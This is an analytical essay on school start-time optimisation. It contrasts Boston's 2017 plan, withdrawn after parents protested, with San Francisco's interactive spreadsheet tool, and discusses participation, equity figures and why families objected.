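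More than 80 people signed up to complain at the committee's next meeting, and some of the audience booed the superintendent, Tommy Chang (WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017)). A petition got nearly 9,000 signatures. On 22 December, Chang withdrew the new times in a letter, reprinted in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. He still thought the schedule would achieve its academic goal, but wrote that it "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He left the job six months later, and Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* reports that many people thought the turmoil contributed.

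Chang's letter suggests that officials did care about disruption but had left it out of their aims. If so, they were right to reject this version of the plan, by the standard of calibrated approval. Dropping the project is harder to defend, because they could have added a limit on disruption and run the algorithm again. Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, had proposed that no school should have to move its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next. She also asked for more openness about the trade-off between staggered times and transport costs (*5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017)). The researchers could have shown how many extra buses her limit would require and how many teenagers would still start before 8:00.

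### What families knew before the list came out

The district had consulted people for 18 months and held 17 meetings, according to the Jamaica Plain Gazette. But people mostly commented on broad aims, before they could see what those aims would mean for their own school. The Boston Education Justice Alliance complained in the Bay State Banner that officials had asked parents about later high school starts but not about earlier elementary ones. The survey was also a poor guide to what disadvantaged families wanted, since schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates.

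In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, the law professor Ellen Goodman thinks explaining the trade-offs and letting families experiment with the model might have helped. Joi Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that he signed a newspaper article criticising the changes, but after meeting the researchers he came to think people would have agreed the new schedule was better overall if they had understood its aims. The Boston Globe later published a simulation in which readers could trade off cost, parents' preferences and students' health, but the plan had already been abandoned, so nobody knows whether the simulation would have changed minds. Parents can agree that a schedule is better for the city and still oppose it because it is worse for their child. Ito doubts that privileged families would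 have given up good start times voluntarily.

Many of the angry parents in the Dorchester Reporter's story supported later high school starts but didn't see why their own school's start time had to change so much. They couldn't have learned that from a trade-off curve for the whole city. The Henderson School, for example, teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other children. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools like it, yet moved its opening from 8:30 to 7:15. If parents could have seen what the district would have had to give up to keep the Henderson's opening at 8:30, they would have had either a reason for the change or evidence of a mistake. Goodman suggests giving families a tool that shows this kind of trade-off.

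### Who lost, and who was meant to gain

Parents complained mostly about practical losses. They described small children waiting for a bus at 6:30 in the morning, and asked who would look after them in the afternoon. At one YMCA, after-school care for two children cost over $700 a month even before the change. Few parents objected to the high school times. Some high school students and their parents celebrated the plan online, but the people who stood to lose were much more vocal, as with the regulators' anti-clotting drug.

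The researchers showed Ito a photograph of the protesters in which nearly all were white, though white families made up only about 15% of the school population. The researchers also noticed that most critics came from wealthier areas.

Less privileged families objected as well as privileged ones. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called the plan "shameful", arguing that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. A single mother told the School Committee that she already couldn't afford after-school programmes for her five children.

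The district's own figures gave such families a reason to object. WGBH reports that 10% of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino students. Under the plan, just under half of each group would start that early. The gap between groups would almost vanish, but more Black and Latino children would have to start early. The hospital's gap in access has the same weakness, because a rule can narrow it by treating fewer patients in both groups. The plan looked better on another measure. According to Goodman, about 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old times, the highest share was 39%, among white students.

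### Blaming the algorithm, and the short notice

Protesters carried signs such as "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". The article Ito signed argued that the protesters should blame the city, which had chosen what the algorithm should optimise. Ito also thinks some people disliked having an algorithm make the decision at all.

Dislike of algorithms cannot fully explain the complaints, because Boston's school district kept the bus routes that the same researchers had already redrawn with an algorithm. Those routes took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year without lengthening the average ride. In June 2026, parents in Edmonds, Washington, made much the same complaints about a 7:20 a.m. start at 12 elementary schools (*Parents urge Edmonds School Board to scrap new 7:20 a.m. elementary start*, Lynnwood Times, 2026). Their objections concerned sleep, dark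 mornings and the burden on low-income families rather than software.

Goodman notes that Boston families had only nine months to prepare. That is a short time to rearrange work and childcare, but San Francisco gave its families less than three months. The single day between the vote and the list may have mattered more. One father called the plan "a fait accompli", and the district suggested ways of coping that included changing schools but not asking it to reconsider a school's times.

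### A spreadsheet in San Francisco

In December 2020, San Francisco's head of school operations asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers, for help. A new state law required that, by July 2022, middle schools start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. Before the pandemic, the city's schools had started at as many as 19 different times.

*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, which Delarue, Sébastien Martin and Zhen Lian published in *Management Science* in January 2026, describes the method they developed. The researchers could calculate a good timetable, which officials couldn't, but they needed officials to tell them what mattered to the schools. If every new request had to go back to the researchers, each group would spend much of its time waiting for the other. In a simple mathematical model of the two groups, reducing this dependence helped more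 than making either group faster.

UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, describes how the tool worked. The researchers replaced Boston's detailed bus calculations with a rougher estimate, which cut each run from about 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They then produced a few thousand timetables that were good enough on cost but differed in other ways. In a Google spreadsheet, officials could tick boxes to set constraints and see the best timetables that met them. If they disliked the results, they could change the constraints and try again.

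This approach assumes that people discover some of their aims only when they see the options. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer make the same point in *Optimization Meets Participation* about drawing school zones in San Francisco, where people struggled to state their preferences before they saw feasible zones.

A later experiment tested the idea with AI models in place of officials. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) used a small version of the problem, with ten schools, three start times and 59,049 possible timetables. One model played a principal, parent or administrator with hidden preferences, and another proposed timetables. The two models reached the best timetable for those preferences in 65% of conversations but in only 17% of single exchanges, even when the simulated person tried to explain everything at the start. The result shows that conversation helps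 software identify what someone already wants. The hidden preferences never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether people form better aims by seeing more options.

San Francisco's officials reviewed the timetables and adjusted them for individual schools. Unlike Boston's officials, they aimed to minimise changes for families, especially at elementary schools. According to the school district's page *School Start and End Times for 2025-26*, the most dramatic changes could have saved $5.1 million a year, while the chosen plan would save about $3 million. The district therefore gave up about $2.1 million a year for its other goals. The page's comparison shows only half of the trade-off, because it gives the savings but not how much disruption the district avoided by giving some of them up.

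The researchers reported larger savings from the chosen plan than the district did, with over $5 million in their paper and nearly $5.5 million in the business school's account. Perhaps the district's figure was a forecast and the others were later counts.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 105 of 125 | 79 of 127 |
| Largest moves | 22 schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
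| Limiting change was a main aim | No | Yes |
| Notice given to families | About nine months | Under 12 weeks |
| Result | Withdrawn after 15 days | In use in 2025–26 |

The San Francisco counts come from the district's announcement of 25 May (SFUSD, 2021). The paper describes new schedules for all 133 schools, presumably including changes to finishing times and the plan's new weekly early finish.

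### What San Francisco's families thought

INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that most of nearly 28,000 elementary school parents and staff in a 2022 survey approved of the changes. That number may include people who never replied, because Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster on the survey, reports 6,304 responses. If nearly 28,000 people were surveyed, the response rate was about 23%, which is plausible because rates at individual schools ranged from under 10% to almost 50%.

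On the poster's scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.26, slightly better than neutral. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, those who got their second 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. Average satisfaction was 3.41 among Asian families, 3.24 among white families and 2.98 among African American families.

The survey covered only elementary and K-8 schools, so it left out most of the teenagers the state law was meant to help. According to SFUSD (2022), it aimed to find out which start times people preferred, how much start times affected their choice of school and how well the current times worked. The survey can therefore help show whether people liked their start times, but it didn't test whether the tool made them more willing to accept a bad one.

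San Francisco's school district moved three more K-8 schools to a 9:30 start in 2022, as planned, and kept the same three standard start times. It has made no general reversal like Boston's.

### What two cities can show

Drossman and colleagues, who include Martin, write that Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded, and that parents and principals were among those who used the tools in San Francisco. But the school district says its staff and leaders chose among the timetables, and the business school and the press release also describe a tool for policymakers. If those accounts are right, most San Francisco families received a finished plan, as Boston's did, and had no more chance to explore the trade-offs. The comparison therefore can't show that letting families use a display prevents protest.

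The two cities offer some evidence that a quick tool helps officials work out their aims, though even that is uncertain. Boston's officials, who had a trade-off curve and several scenarios, chose a plan that ignored disruption, while San Francisco's, who could keep revising their constraints, chose one that limited it. But Delarue and Martin, who built San Francisco's tool, had seen what happened in Boston, so they might have raised disruption whatever tool they built.

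The state law also gave San Francisco's officials a deadline and someone else to blame. And the pandemic had disrupted families' routines for over a year, so many had no settled timetable to lose. But the pandemic alone didn't prevent anger elsewhere. WHYY's *Philly schools finalize new bell schedule running counter to doctors* reports that parents and principals felt blindsided when Philadelphia changed its start times during the same period. Philadelphia's plan also differed from San Francisco's in that it moved many high schools earlier.

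Nobody randomly assigned cities to one method or the other, and most of the evidence about San Francisco's method comes from its designers. They believe it was the first successful use of optimisation to change school start times in the United States. But Education Next describes other districts that have made similar changes and kept them, so a district can succeed without optimisation.

An interactive method does not guarantee that a district will act. San Francisco's school board approved the new zones in 2020, but the advocacy group GrowSF reports in *SFUSD Pushes Back Enrollment Overhaul* (2026) that a revised proposal will not reach the board until April 2027 and could not take effect before the 2028–29 school year.

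### Forming a plan and defending one

Officials who see a Pareto front before they have settled their aims can add a value they had forgotten or reject a trade-off they dislike. A display that appears after the decision can only explain or defend it, as Boston's equity figures did when Chang presented them to the School Committee after the new times had been announced. Parents who can't change a plan have good reason to treat a chart in its favour as advocacy, even if every number is right.

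Boston could have published several draft timetables before the vote, including one with Wu's one-hour limit. Each draft could have listed every school's times, the number of buses and the share of teenagers starting before 8:00. Parents might then have asked for changes while officials could still make them. The drafts might also have alarmed more parents, because those whose school's times changed in only one draft would still have had a reason to protest. But protests are more useful before a plan is finished, because they can show officials which value it leaves out.

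### Anger at a taboo or at a loss

Some of the protest in Boston sounded like outrage at a taboo trade-off. Petitioners asked for changes based on what was healthy for children, "not what is healthy for the bus budget", according to Boston magazine's *City Councilors Criticize Changes to Boston Public School Start Times*. They set a sacred value, children's health, against money, as in the story of Robert and the child's transplant.

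Parents' objection to an ordinary loss explains more of the evidence. They objected to changes at their own schools but largely accepted the high school times, even though the same plan weighed children's sleep against buses in both cases. In San Francisco, parents' satisfaction varied with the start time they got. Chang could also describe the plan less offensively, since it gave up some small children's sleep for teenagers' sleep and a fairer timetable, but people still jeered when he spoke about fairness at the School Committee meeting.

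People may also use the language of sacred values because it is more persuasive than saying they have lost a convenient start time. They can sincerely object on both grounds. Counting petition signatures by school would help separate the two explanations. Anger about personal losses should concentrate signatures at the schools whose times moved furthest, while anger that the district had weighed children against money should also produce many signatures from the 20 schools whose times stayed the same.

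The two kinds of anger call for different responses. People who object to a taboo trade often say that no amount of money would be enough, but the single mother of five in Boston asked the School Committee who would pay for after-school care. Money could have resolved much of her objection, and the district expected to save up to $18 million.
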